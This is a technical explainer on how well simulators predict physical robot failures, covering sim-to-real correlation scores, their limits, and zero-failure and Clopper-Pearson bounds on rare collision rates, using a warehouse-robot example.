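# Quantifying the sim-to-real gap with few physical trials

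## What does it mean for a simulator to predict physical failures?

A robot or an automated vehicle acts through its controller (usually called a policy in robot learning), the program that chooses its movements from what its sensors register. Engineers do most of their testing in a simulator, a computer model of the machine and its surroundings, where a mission costs almost nothing and hurts nobody. Physical trials are slow and expensive. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a self-driving car on a track in California. Eight people spent half a day setting up one pedestrian crossing and another half day completing about 25 runs. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues report in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) that most research studies of robot arms base their success rates on roughly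 20 to 40 physical trials.

No simulator copies the world exactly, and roboticists call the discrepancy the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the performance gap, which is the difference between a controller's average score in simulation and its average score in reality. A controller that tolerates a wrong friction value can score equally well in both. A controller trained in the simulator can also score highly there by exploiting the simulator's errors, and then fail in reality.

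Predicting failures depends on the performance gap, which has been studied less than one might expect. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, mapped 235 studies and found that about three quarters try to narrow the reality gap, but warned that narrowing it does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests have the same outcome. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of software agents that write programs for robots, likewise notes that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on the physical robot.

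### A warehouse robot and some notation

Suppose a robot carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. The warehouse's owner will accept at most one collision with a person per 100,000 missions. The robot's makers have run 10 million missions in a simulator and counted 10 such collisions, or one per million. They have also run 300 missions in the real building without a collision. The simulated rate is a tenth of the owner's limit, so the makers would like to report it without doing any further work.

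A *scenario* is the full set of starting and surrounding conditions of one mission, including the route, the load, the light, the state of the floor, and who is walking where. The *operating distribution* describes how often each kind of scenario occurs in actual use, such as a mission on a quiet night shift or one during the December rush. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile.

For any scenario, let *Y* equal 1 if the physical robot strikes someone and 0 if it does not. Let *S* record the simulated outcome in the same way. These are failure indicators, and their averages over the operating distribution are the two quantities of interest:

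*p* = the average of *Y*, the real failure probability

*q* = the average of *S*, the simulated failure probability

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) sets up the problem in much the same way. This setup is convenient because a failure probability becomes an ordinary mean, so the standard theory of estimating means applies. Here *n* is the number of physical missions (300) and *N* is the number of simulated ones (10 million). The owner's requirement is *p* ≤ 1/100,000, and the 10 simulated strikes are evidence about *q*.

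### Paired trials and unpredicted failures

To connect *p* with *q*, a tester runs the same scenario both physically and in simulation, which is called a *paired trial*. Someone has to rebuild the real scene in the simulator, and anything they leave out cannot affect the simulated result. Badithela and colleagues treat this step as a function from real environments to simulated ones.

Two of the possible outcomes are disagreements. In a false alarm the simulated robot fails and the physical one does not, which costs engineers time. In an *unpredicted failure* the simulated mission goes well and the physical robot hits someone. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the state of mind that follows from missed failures "false confidence". Let *f* be the probability of a false alarm and *u* the probability of an unpredicted failure, both over the operating distribution. Then

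*p* = *q* + *u* − *f*

The real failure rate *p* equals the simulated rate *q*, plus the rate *u* of failures the simulator missed, minus the rate *f* of false alarms. Every false alarm is also a simulated failure, so *f* cannot exceed *q*, and therefore *p* cannot be smaller than *u*. If the simulator misses more than one strike in 100,000 missions, the robot fails its requirement, whether the simulated count was ten strikes or zero. Ten million simulated missions estimate *q* quite well but provide no information about *u*, so the makers cannot report one in a million as the real figure.

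The track experiment gives a rough idea of how large *u* is in practice. Fremont and colleagues simulated 1,294 versions of a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing in front of a turning car, picked seven, and ran them 23 times on the track with a dummy. They counted a run as safe if the centres of the car and pedestrian stayed more than 2.5 metres apart. Eight runs repeated tests that had been unsafe in simulation, and five of those were also unsafe on the track, including one collision. Fifteen runs repeated tests that had been safe in simulation, and one of those was unsafe on the track, where the car came within 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

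Two more runs of the same test ended at 6.36 and 5.73 metres, close to the simulated value. The outcome therefore depended on details that nobody controlled, as well as on the scenario the team wrote down. One in fifteen is also not an estimate of *u* for city traffic, because the team chose tests they found interesting, some of them because they were close to known failures.

In a newer experiment on a small wheeled robot, the simulator missed more failures. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, added patches of noise to the robot's camera images and compared simulated with physical outcomes. The simulator's precision was 0.95, so 95% of the failures it predicted also happened on the robot. Its recall was 0.67, so it missed about a third of the physical failures. Its predictions of failure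 were therefore much more trustworthy than its predictions of success. Again, the images were deliberately damaged, and the share of failures missed in ordinary driving could be quite different.

### Bias, variance and the 95% bound

*Bias* is the part of an estimate's error that remains however many trials the tester runs. *Variance* measures how much the estimate changes from one batch of trials to the next. If the makers repeated their 10 million simulated missions, they would nearly always count between 4 and 17 strikes, which is a small variance for such a rare event. But as an estimate of *p*, the result has a bias of *q* − *p*, which another 10 million runs would not change.

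The 300 physical missions are unbiased if the testers drew them from the operating distribution, but they are far too few for an event this rare. A robot that strikes someone once in 10,000 missions, ten times the permitted rate, would usually complete 300 without incident. Mahboob and colleagues cite this problem as the "curse of rarity". The number of trials needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly inversely proportional to that rate.

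More trials reduce the variance at the usual rate only if they are *independent*, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for another. Three hundred missions run in one afternoon down the same aisle, past the same three workers, reduce it much less than three hundred spread over a year.

*Correlation* is the degree to which two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Correlation between *Y* and *S* makes a simulator useful, although correlation between physical trials is a nuisance. Even perfect correlation does not imply agreement. If every controller failed exactly half as often in simulation as in reality, the two sets of failure rates would be perfectly correlated, but every simulated rate would be wrong.

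A statistician can compute an *upper confidence bound* on *p* from a set of trials. Over repeated tests, a 95% bound is guaranteed to lie above the true *p* at least 95% of the time. This probability is over the random draw of the trials, as Badithela and colleagues make explicit in their formal definition, and *p* itself is a fixed, unknown number.

The 95% attached to a bound on *p* describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many repeated uses, provided every assumption behind the calculation is correct. It is not the probability that *p* lies below the particular value just computed. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes this point about confidence intervals, and it also applies to one-sided bounds. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not. Assigning a probability to *p* itself requires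 a prior distribution, a statement of what was believable before the test. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found this misreading in every group that researchers have studied, including people with long experience.

A bound can also be valid but useless, such as "*p* is at most 1". A bound that the makers compute from simulated missions alone may be very tight, but it is a bound on *q* rather than *p*.

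### Where simulation and reality part ways

Aljalbout and colleagues list many causes of the sim-to-real gap, including drops in battery voltage and lost radio messages. Four of these causes matter most for a robot that works among people.

Simulators have long been criticized for how they model contact. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) tuned three popular simulators to reproduce 550 recorded tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The two more accurate ones misplaced the cube by about 14% of its width on average, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and came to rest on a different face. The paper found no property that predicted which tosses would be simulated badly, though many of them involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction. The best-fitting friction coefficients were 0.10, 0.22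 and 0.36, against a measured 0.18, so tuning had partly compensated for other errors by changing the friction. Even when the average error is small, occasional large errors are a problem for counting rare strikes.

Sensors and rendering cause a separate problem, because a controller that steers by camera reacts to images, and simulated images differ from real ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. When the researchers varied the wording of the instructions, one simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked the five policies in their physical order. When they varied lighting, blur and contrast, the same simulator's ranking had zero rank correlation with the physical one, and the policy that did best on the real arm came fourth in simulation. The physical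 ranking is uncertain because each policy had only five physical runs per task and type of change. Still, the images are the most likely cause of the mismatch, because the same simulator matched the physical ranking when the wording varied.

People are harder to model than tables. Simulated pedestrians tend to follow a simple rule for avoiding collisions, and real ones are more cautious around a robot. *HEIGHT* (2024) prepares a robot for real crowds by giving simulated pedestrians a wider safety margin and making those outside the robot's view freeze when they are about to collide with it. This is sensible for training, but if the warehouse makers counted strikes in such a simulator, they would probably miss strikes on workers who step backwards into the robot's path. *PopNavShift* (2026), a stress test of robots under changed pedestrian populations, represents people as discs and gives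 the robot perfect knowledge of its immediate surroundings. Switching to other pedestrian models in that test changed how some controllers ranked. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) attributes real-world failures to unmodelled human behaviour, noisy perception and people hidden behind objects.

Even if a simulator models physics, images and people perfectly, a tester can miss failures by running the wrong scenarios. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers tried a tool that searches for obstacle layouts on which a robot fails. They were mostly not worried about the reality gap and said the failures matched those on real robots. One of their reservations was that real obstacles are "rarely as uniform as the cubes or cylinders used in testing". An irregular obstacle in the warehouse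 might be a pallet whose load juts out at chest height, above the beam of a sensor mounted near the floor. The mix of scenarios matters too. If the makers simulated mostly empty aisles, for example, ten strikes in 10 million missions would not estimate *q*, because the count does so only when each kind of scenario is simulated as often as it occurs in real work.

### Three questions that need different evidence

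People who ask whether a simulator "predicts" reality may want to know any of three things.

An engineer may want to know which of two controllers is better. The simulator can be wrong about both, provided it is wrong by similar amounts, and the way to check is to see whether they rank in the same order on the physical robot. *DREAM* (2026), which rebuilds a robot's workspace in simulation, ranked three policies in their real order on both of its tasks but understated how often they succeeded. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) produced scores that were slightly too high on most tasks but correlated strongly with real results. Either simulator could help an engineer choose a policy, but estimating that policy's failure rate would require a correction.

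A simulator's users may want to know how often one controller fails on average. The simulated failure rate then has to match the physical one, and checking this takes paired simulated and physical trials drawn from the operating distribution. Published averages are a poor substitute. For Code as Policies, in which a language model writes the robot's program, *When the World Is the Test Suite* gives a reported physical success rate that is 51.1% of the simulated rate, and notes that the comparison is not paired. Some of that shortfall may come from differences in tasks or conditions between the two sets of tests.

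Or they may want to know how rarely a controller fails catastrophically, as the warehouse owner does. Agreement on ordinary missions is almost no evidence that a simulator can predict such failures. A simulator with no physics and no people in it, which returns "no strike" for every mission, would match all 300 physical missions. The owner needs evidence from scenarios in which strikes happen, and 300 ordinary missions may not include any such scenarios.

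## Does a simulator that ranks controllers correctly also predict how often they fail?

To show that a simulator is trustworthy, researchers usually run several controllers both in the simulator and on a physical robot, then report how well the two sets of results agree. Some correlations published in 2026 reach 0.98 or 0.99. Correlations this high help an engineer who has to choose a controller. Working through the scores by hand helps show how useful these correlations are to the warehouse owner, who needs a failure rate.

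### Four scores

Suppose a team tests *K* controllers. Let *p*ᵢ be the real failure rate of controller *i* and *q*ᵢ its simulated failure rate. (Most papers use success rates instead, which changes only the sign of the last score below.)

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of rates lie to a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*q*ᵢ − *q̄*)² × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²]

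The bars denote averages over the controllers. The score is 1 whenever the points lie exactly on a rising line, whatever its slope and intercept.

*Spearman rank correlation* replaces every rate with its rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two controllers tie, this simplifies to

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / [*K*(*K*² − 1)]

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between controller *i*'s simulated rank and its real one.

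*Mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, also takes account of how much a ranking mistake matters. If the simulator puts two controllers in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real failure rates. If it puts them in the right order, the violation is zero. MMRV takes the worst violation involving each controller and averages these:

MMRV = (1/*K*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ| × *w*ᵢⱼ

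Here *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if simulation and reality disagree about the order of *i* and *j*, and 0 otherwise. Zero is the best score.

*Mean bias error* is the average signed difference between the rates:

MBE = (1/*K*) Σ(*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

With failure rates, a negative value means that the simulator makes the controllers look safer than they are.

Such scores are fairly new in robotics. In 2020, Kadian, Truong and colleagues proposed a sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is Pearson's *r* applied to simulated and physical results. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, this early work showed that good simulated performance does not imply good real performance, and that researchers have to check even a realistic-looking simulator against paired physical measurements. Li, Hsu and colleagues introduced MMRV in 2024 with SIMPLER, a set of simulated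 test scenes for robot arms. MMRV corrects a flaw in rank correlation, which penalizes a swap of two nearly equal controllers as heavily as a swap of a good one and a bad one.

The table applies all four scores to three invented simulators.

| | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Controller 3 | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV | Mean bias error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 10% | 20% | 30% | | | | |
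| Simulator A | 1% | 2% | 3% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | −18 points |
| Simulator B | 18% | 16% | 29% | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.067 | +1 point |
| Simulator C | 30% | 20% | 10% | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.167 | 0 |

Simulator A understates every failure rate tenfold but still gets a perfect result on three of the four scores: Pearson correlation, Spearman and MMRV. Pearson correlation doesn't measure the slope of the line relating simulated to real rates, and Spearman and MMRV use the simulated rates only to rank the controllers. Simulator B's failure rates are all within 8 points of the real ones, but it swaps the first two controllers and does worse on those three scores.

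Mean bias error detects A's problem, but it can miss errors of opposite sign because they cancel. Simulator C reverses the order of the controllers and still has zero bias, because its error on controller 1 cancels its error on controller 3. Some studies therefore report the *mean absolute error*, which averages the sizes of the errors and ignores their signs. It is 18 points for A, 4.3 for B and 13.3 for C. Simulator A is the best of the three for picking a controller, but B is much better for estimating controller 3's failure rate.

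### What recent comparisons found

*A Practical Recipe* tested three simulators on the same five policies. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks in simulation and on the physical arm, and varied the object layout, the objects, the images and the wording of the instructions. They made 1,115 physical runs and 11,800 simulated ones. The average Spearman correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM, a simulator from 2025 with more realistic graphics. SIMPLER's average covers only three of the four kinds of change, because it has no test with unfamiliar objects. VLA-Arena's average is not very informative, because its results for changed wording and changed images were so far apart. The researchers warn against reading the results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

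A side experiment in REALM replaced the banana in a pick-and-place task with corn, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, with the policies briefly retrained for each object. The success rates changed from object to object, but the ranking of the policies never did. The researchers take this as good news, since a simulator can apparently rank policies without copying every object exactly. But it also means that a correct ranking is weak evidence that the simulated success rates are accurate. All versions of the task produced the same ranking, but their success rates differed, so they cannot all match the physical task.

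The highest correlation with physical results over more than a handful of policies comes from a learned world model, which generates video of what a robot's cameras would see after each action. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started its world model from the first camera images of real trials and let eight policies act inside the generated video. GPT-4o, a commercial language model, then graded the 4,186 videos. The policies' average grades had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with RoboArena, a leaderboard built from physical trials. Comparing the policies this way took only about 100 hours of computing on a single high-end graphics processor.

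However, the grades measure progress on a scale from 0 to 5, not whether the robot failed. The grader also gave credit for whatever the policy had achieved before the generated video went wrong. This is a sensible way to compare policies fairly, but it discards information needed to calculate a failure rate. When Jeon and colleagues replaced the grades with plain success or failure, the Spearman correlation dropped to 0.922.

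Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility, and ran the policies again. Because the correlation with the leaderboard was still 0.970, they suggest that the method could evaluate policies safely before anyone deploys them in such places. But the leaderboard contains no trials in spacecraft or mines, so the correlation shows only that the policies that did better in ordinary rooms also did better in the edited scenes. How often any of them would fail in a real mine is still unknown.

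Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (*SimFoundry*, 2026) built simulated scenes automatically from video and reported an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks. They also tested an earlier system, PolaRiS, whose correlation was more than 0.59 lower, so at most about 0.32. PolaRiS users normally get better results by first retraining each policy briefly on simulated data, but Ranawaka and colleagues skipped that step for both systems. Because a competitor ran the comparison, it is weaker evidence about PolaRiS than about the importance of the retraining.

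*A Practical Recipe* found a similar effect. Light retraining in REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, and ten demonstrations per task worked better than five or twenty. This seems fine for choosing among policies, but the simulated failure rate is that of the retrained policy, and the company may deploy the original one.

The reference for the simulated scores also matters. Some evaluations of world models use a conventional simulator as the reference because it is cheaper than testing on hardware. A high correlation then shows that the two simulators agree, but they may share errors.

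### How much can five controllers show?

All of these correlations come from a small number of controllers, and a correlation computed from few points is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is the *Fisher transformation*, which stretches the scale of *r* so that its sampling error becomes roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with standard error 1/√(*K* − 3)

If five controllers give *r* = 0.9, then *z* is 1.47 with a standard error of 1/√2, or 0.71. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.09 to 2.86, which converts to 0.09 to 0.99 for the correlation, so the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to almost perfect.

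With eight controllers and *r* = 0.989, as in *RoboWorld*, the same calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.94 to 0.998, which is a solid result. With three controllers, the formula divides by zero, so it gives no interval. *DREAM* reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 from three controllers per task. SimFoundry's average correlation of 0.911 covers seven tasks, four with five controllers each and three with only three each.

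Rank correlations have the same problem. Five controllers can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the true order, so a simulator that ranked them at random would score 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. REALM's 0.70 is an average over four kinds of change, which is harder to reach by chance, although the four rankings are not independent because they involve the same policies. Those five policies also come from only two families of models, so they are probably less informative than five unrelated ones.

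The small number of physical runs adds to the uncertainty. *A Practical Recipe* ran each policy about 45 times per kind of change. For success rates near 50%, the measured difference between two policies then has a standard error of roughly 10 percentage points. If two policies' success rates differ by less than that, even a perfect simulator might appear to rank them wrongly.

The correlation *r* also depends on which controllers the researchers chose. Suppose a simulator's result for each controller is off by a random error of about 10 points. If the controllers' real success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation will be about 0.95. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the same simulator will have a correlation of about 0.45. *DREAM* trained one of its three policies from scratch to get a wider range of performance. This is a reasonable way to test a simulator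 over its whole range, but it also makes a high correlation easier to get. The warehouse makers would more likely compare successive versions of one controller, which perform similarly and are therefore hard to rank.

### The right order with the wrong rates

Real simulators, like the invented simulator A, can rank controllers correctly and still get their success rates wrong. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) reconstructed three scenes from camera footage and compared two policies on three tasks in each. They ran each policy 20 times physically and 80 times in simulation for every task in every scene. The simulator ranked the two policies correctly in eight of the nine comparisons. Random guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time, so the simulator was clearly useful for choosing between policies. But its success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage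 points.

In the one comparison that the simulator appeared to rank wrongly, the first policy succeeded in 40% of runs on the physical robot and the second in 35%, a difference of one run out of 20. In simulation, they succeeded in 37.5% and 73.75%. The physical difference is too small to be confident that the simulator's order was wrong, but the simulated success rate for the second policy was almost 39 points higher than the physical rate.

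The team then deliberately damaged the reconstructed scenes to see how the rankings would change. In one comparison, cutting a large hole in the simulated ceiling reduced the better policy from 25 successes in 80 runs to 7, while the worse policy went from 1 to 4. The order stayed the same, so this comparison still counted as correct, even though the better policy's success rate had fallen from 31% to 9%. Nishizawa and colleagues say that ranking agreement and error in the rates are different outcomes and that neither can replace the other.

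Objects in their simulator tended to creep out of the robot's grip, so they attached an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touched it. This would matter a great deal to anyone counting failures, because it suppresses those in which the object slips. Both policies benefit, so the simulator may well still rank them correctly, but it won't predict failures caused by slips on the physical robot.

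In *DREAM*, by contrast, the simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks (MMRV of zero) but underestimated success by 7 to 14 percentage points in five of the six cases. Each policy had 15 physical trials per task, so one trial changes the success rate by almost 7 points. No single gap is therefore strong evidence of bias, although all five had the same sign. Underestimating success is much better than missing collisions, but it would be unwise to count on the error having that direction.

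The clearest evidence that bias and ranking can change separately comes from surgery. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) adapted a video world model to a surgical robot and tested three policies, each in half-trained and fully trained versions, on four tasks with needle and thread. People watched the generated videos and judged whether the robot had succeeded. On average, the simulated success rates were 14 points too high. Sometimes the video showed a needle snapping into a gripper that was not aligned with it.

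The team also trained a version of the world model without recordings of failed attempts. It overestimated success rates by 32.5 points, more than twice the original model's bias. MMRV barely changed, rising from 0.129 to 0.146, and on the knot-tying task this version ranked the policies better than the original did. Judged by MMRV alone, the recordings of failures would have seemed to make little difference.

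This is a concern for the warehouse makers if they plan to learn a simulator from their own records. None of their physical missions contains a strike, so a world model trained on them would have no example of the event they want to count.

### Correlation across controllers and across scenarios

All the correlations above treat each controller as one point, with its average simulated result on one axis and its average physical result on the other. A different calculation takes a single controller and treats each paired trial as a point. It asks whether the missions that fail in simulation are the ones that fail physically. With the failure indicators *Y* and *S* from the previous section, this scenario-level correlation is

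corr(*Y*, *S*) = [P(*Y* = 1 and *S* = 1) − *pq*] / √[*p*(1 − *p*) *q*(1 − *q*)]

The two kinds of correlation can be very different. Suppose three controllers fail in 10, 20 and 30% of missions, both in reality and in simulation. All four scores, including the mean bias error, are then perfect. But suppose the physical robot fails only on wet floors, while the simulated one fails only when its load touches a shelf, because of a flaw in the contact model. For the first controller, 1,000 paired missions would contain about 100 physical failures that the simulator missed and 100 false alarms, giving a scenario-level correlation of −0.11. The average rates match only because the two kinds of error happen to be equally frequent, and they would no longer match if the warehouse floors were dry.

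A high scenario-level correlation does not guarantee an accurate failure rate either. If a controller fails in 20% of physical missions, and the simulator predicts half of those failures with no false alarms, the correlation is 0.67 but the simulated failure rate is only 10%.

Correlation across controllers mostly reflects general competence. A policy that is poor at grasping will probably do badly in any simulator that includes grasping. Scenario-level correlation is harder to achieve because the simulator has to model the particular circumstances accurately. This is the correlation that lets simulated runs replace some physical ones when estimating a failure rate, as in the work of Badithela and colleagues.

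Some researchers have started to measure agreement on individual trials. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, had people compare generated videos with the physical trials they were meant to reproduce. A video scores 2 or 3 if it ends in the same outcome as the physical trial and 0 or 1 if it does not, with the higher score in each pair given for more realistic motion. The paper reports 324,000 simulated runs, but these are short segments, with 20 to 30 in each episode. That makes about 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes, which is still a large number. The scale gives missed failures and false alarms the same low scores, although the difference matters for safety.

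### What rank agreement is good for

Ranking is often what a development team needs. If the warehouse makers have ten versions of their controller, they cannot test each one on 300 physical missions, but they can run all ten in simulation and use the physical missions to test the most promising.

MMRV even gives a limit on how much a wrong choice can cost. Suppose the simulator's favourite fails more often in reality than the truly best controller, by a margin Δ. The simulator has then put those two in the wrong order, so each of them has a worst violation of at least Δ. Two of the *K* terms in the average are therefore at least Δ, and if the simulator produced no ties,

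Δ ≤ *K* × MMRV / 2

In *A Practical Recipe*, REALM ranked the physically best policy first for three of the four kinds of change. For the fourth, changed images, its top-ranked policy came second on the real arm. Its MMRV there was 0.046 with five policies, so that policy's measured physical success rate was at most 11.5 points below the best. VLA-Arena had a rank correlation of zero on the same test but ranked the same policy first, so a poor rank correlation over the whole list does not always mean a poor top choice.

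The controller version with the fewest simulated failures tends to fail more often than its simulated rate suggests, because choosing the lowest rate favors versions that were lucky or that benefit from the simulator's errors. This bias grows as a team tries more versions.

### What a failure estimate needs

To predict how often a controller fails, a simulator has to be *calibrated*, meaning that its failure rate matches the physical one within a stated margin. Ideally, the rates should match separately for each important kind of mission, such as night shifts, tall loads and crowded aisles. Otherwise the overall match may result from errors that cancel out, like those of simulator C, and may disappear when the mix of missions changes. The tester also needs *u*, the rate of unpredicted failures.

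If a simulator's results lie close to a straight line, an engineer could fit the line on controllers with known failure rates and use it to correct the result for the next one. For Simulator A, this would mean multiplying its failure rates by ten. This can work when failures are common and the new controller resembles the old ones. For the warehouse robot, the same correction would turn one simulated strike per million missions into one per 100,000, which is exactly the owner's limit. But there is no particular reason to expect a factor fitted to dropped objects to apply to collisions with people.

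The predictions are also far too imprecise. After the best straight-line correction, the typical remaining error is √(1 − *r*²) times the spread of the real failure rates. Even with *r* = 0.989 and a spread of 10 points, the error is about 1.5 percentage points. The makers need to show that the failure rate is within the owner's limit of 0.001%, and this error is about 1,500 times that limit.

When strikes are rare, all four scores can become useless, even though two of them look excellent. If the makers test three controllers for 300 physical missions each and none of them hits anyone, all three measured failure rates are zero. Pearson and Spearman correlation are then undefined. MMRV is zero, its best possible value, whatever the simulator predicted, because the measured rates don't differ and so there is no ranking to get wrong. If the simulated rates are around one in a million, the mean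 bias error is also around one in a million, which looks excellent. But this error is calculated against a measured rate of zero, and 300 missions without a strike are far too few to show that the real rate is that low.

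## How many physical trials does it take to bound a failure rate?

The warehouse makers have recorded 300 physical missions without a strike. That rules out the higher strike rates, and a short calculation gives the cut-off.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each mission ends in a strike with probability *p*, independently of the others. One mission is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* missions in a row are clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a chance of exactly 5%:

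(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true strike rate is above the bound, fewer than 5% of tests are clean, so a tester who reports the bound after a clean test will be wrong at most 5% of the time.

For *n* = 300, the bound is 0.99%, so the makers can claim with 95% confidence that the robot strikes someone in fewer than about one mission in 100. The owner's limit is a thousand times lower.

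A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. Hence

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of complication-free operations on more than 30 patients. With only 10 trials, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

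The 3 is specific to a one-sided 95% bound. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a more general formula because it works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, for example, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The bound is easy to mistake for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, regulators use the rule of three to assign a frequency to side effects that appeared only after a drug went on sale. This can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is. The warehouse robot may likewise be far safer than one strike in 100 missions, but 300 missions are too few to show it.

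Rearranging the rule gives the number of missions the makers need, *n* ≈ 3/*p*. For a limit of one in 100,000, that is about 300,000 missions without a failure. At ten minutes per mission, a single robot working day and night would need almost six years.

### When the test includes failures

The standard bound for a test with failures comes from Clopper and Pearson, who published it in 1934. It uses the same reasoning. If the robot fails *k* times in *n* missions, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *k* or fewer failures would have a chance of 5%:

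Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* missions fail. With *k* = 0 only one term remains, and the formula is the zero-failure bound again. For other values of *k* a computer solves it. (A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end instead, which raises the upper end. After a clean test it is about 3.7/*n*.)

Solving the formula for *n* gives the length of test needed for each bound.

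| Upper bound on failure rate (95%) | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.001% (the owner's limit) | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | about 630,000 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.7 million | about 6.3 million |

Allowing one failure makes the test almost 60% longer. The tester should choose a column before starting, because extending the test after a failure gives a bad robot another chance to pass. Sequential methods can account for this.

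Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, had two robot arms flip a pancake and serve it on a plate, and recorded whether the robot collided with anything. Policy A had no collisions in 18 runs, policy B had two in 17, and policy C had none in 23. If the runs were independent, the formula gives 95% upper bounds on the collision rate of 15%, 33% and 12%. Policy C's bound is lower than policy A's only because policy C had more runs. Policy C was the worst at the task, succeeding in four of its 23 runs.

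The two collisions are weak evidence that B is more dangerous than A. If A and B were equally prone to collide, both collisions would still fall among B's runs about 23% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson bound is slightly looser than necessary. Failures come in whole numbers, so a 95% bound usually holds more than 95% of the time. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) removed the excess by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. They tested a robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. With another red object on the table, it succeeded in 4 of 50 runs. Their lower bound on its success rate was 3.5%, compared with about 2.8% from Clopper–Pearson.

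The gain is real, but two testers with identical results can now report different bounds. After a test with no failures, one random draw in twenty gives an upper bound of exactly zero on the failure rate. The 95% guarantee still holds, but I doubt any warehouse owner would accept a bound of zero.

Many robotics papers instead use the *Wilson interval*, an approximation. After 300 clean missions, its one-sided upper bound is 0.89%, slightly below the exact 0.99%. A robot with a failure rate just above 0.89% would have a clean test 6.8% of the time, so the Wilson bound can be wrong more often than the nominal 5%. The difference hardly matters for a success rate near 50%, but Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a safety claim.

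### Failures per hour or per mile

Some systems run continuously, and there is no natural unit to call a trial. Engineers then count failures per hour or per mile. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the number of failures in *T* hours follows a *Poisson distribution*, and the chance of having none is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5% gives

λ = 3.00/*T*

With one failure the numerator is 4.74, and with two it is 6.30. The table above also reflects these numbers, because the binomial and Poisson calculations give nearly the same results for rare events. The same formula gives the mileage a road vehicle needs.

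The practicality of testing can depend on whether the failure rate is measured per use or per hour. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, considered software that must fail at most once in a million uses. Showing this at 99% confidence takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's laboratory, part of the UK defence ministry, had an automated setup that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could finish in under eight minutes. If the requirement is instead one failure per million hours, the same confidence takes 4.61 million hours of testing, or about 526 years on one machine, which Ashmore described as "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

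Even the eight-minute version assumes that the test hardware behaves like the real hardware and that inputs occur as often in the test as in actual use. A warehouse robot combines the disadvantages of both cases, because its requirement is per mission but each mission still takes real time.

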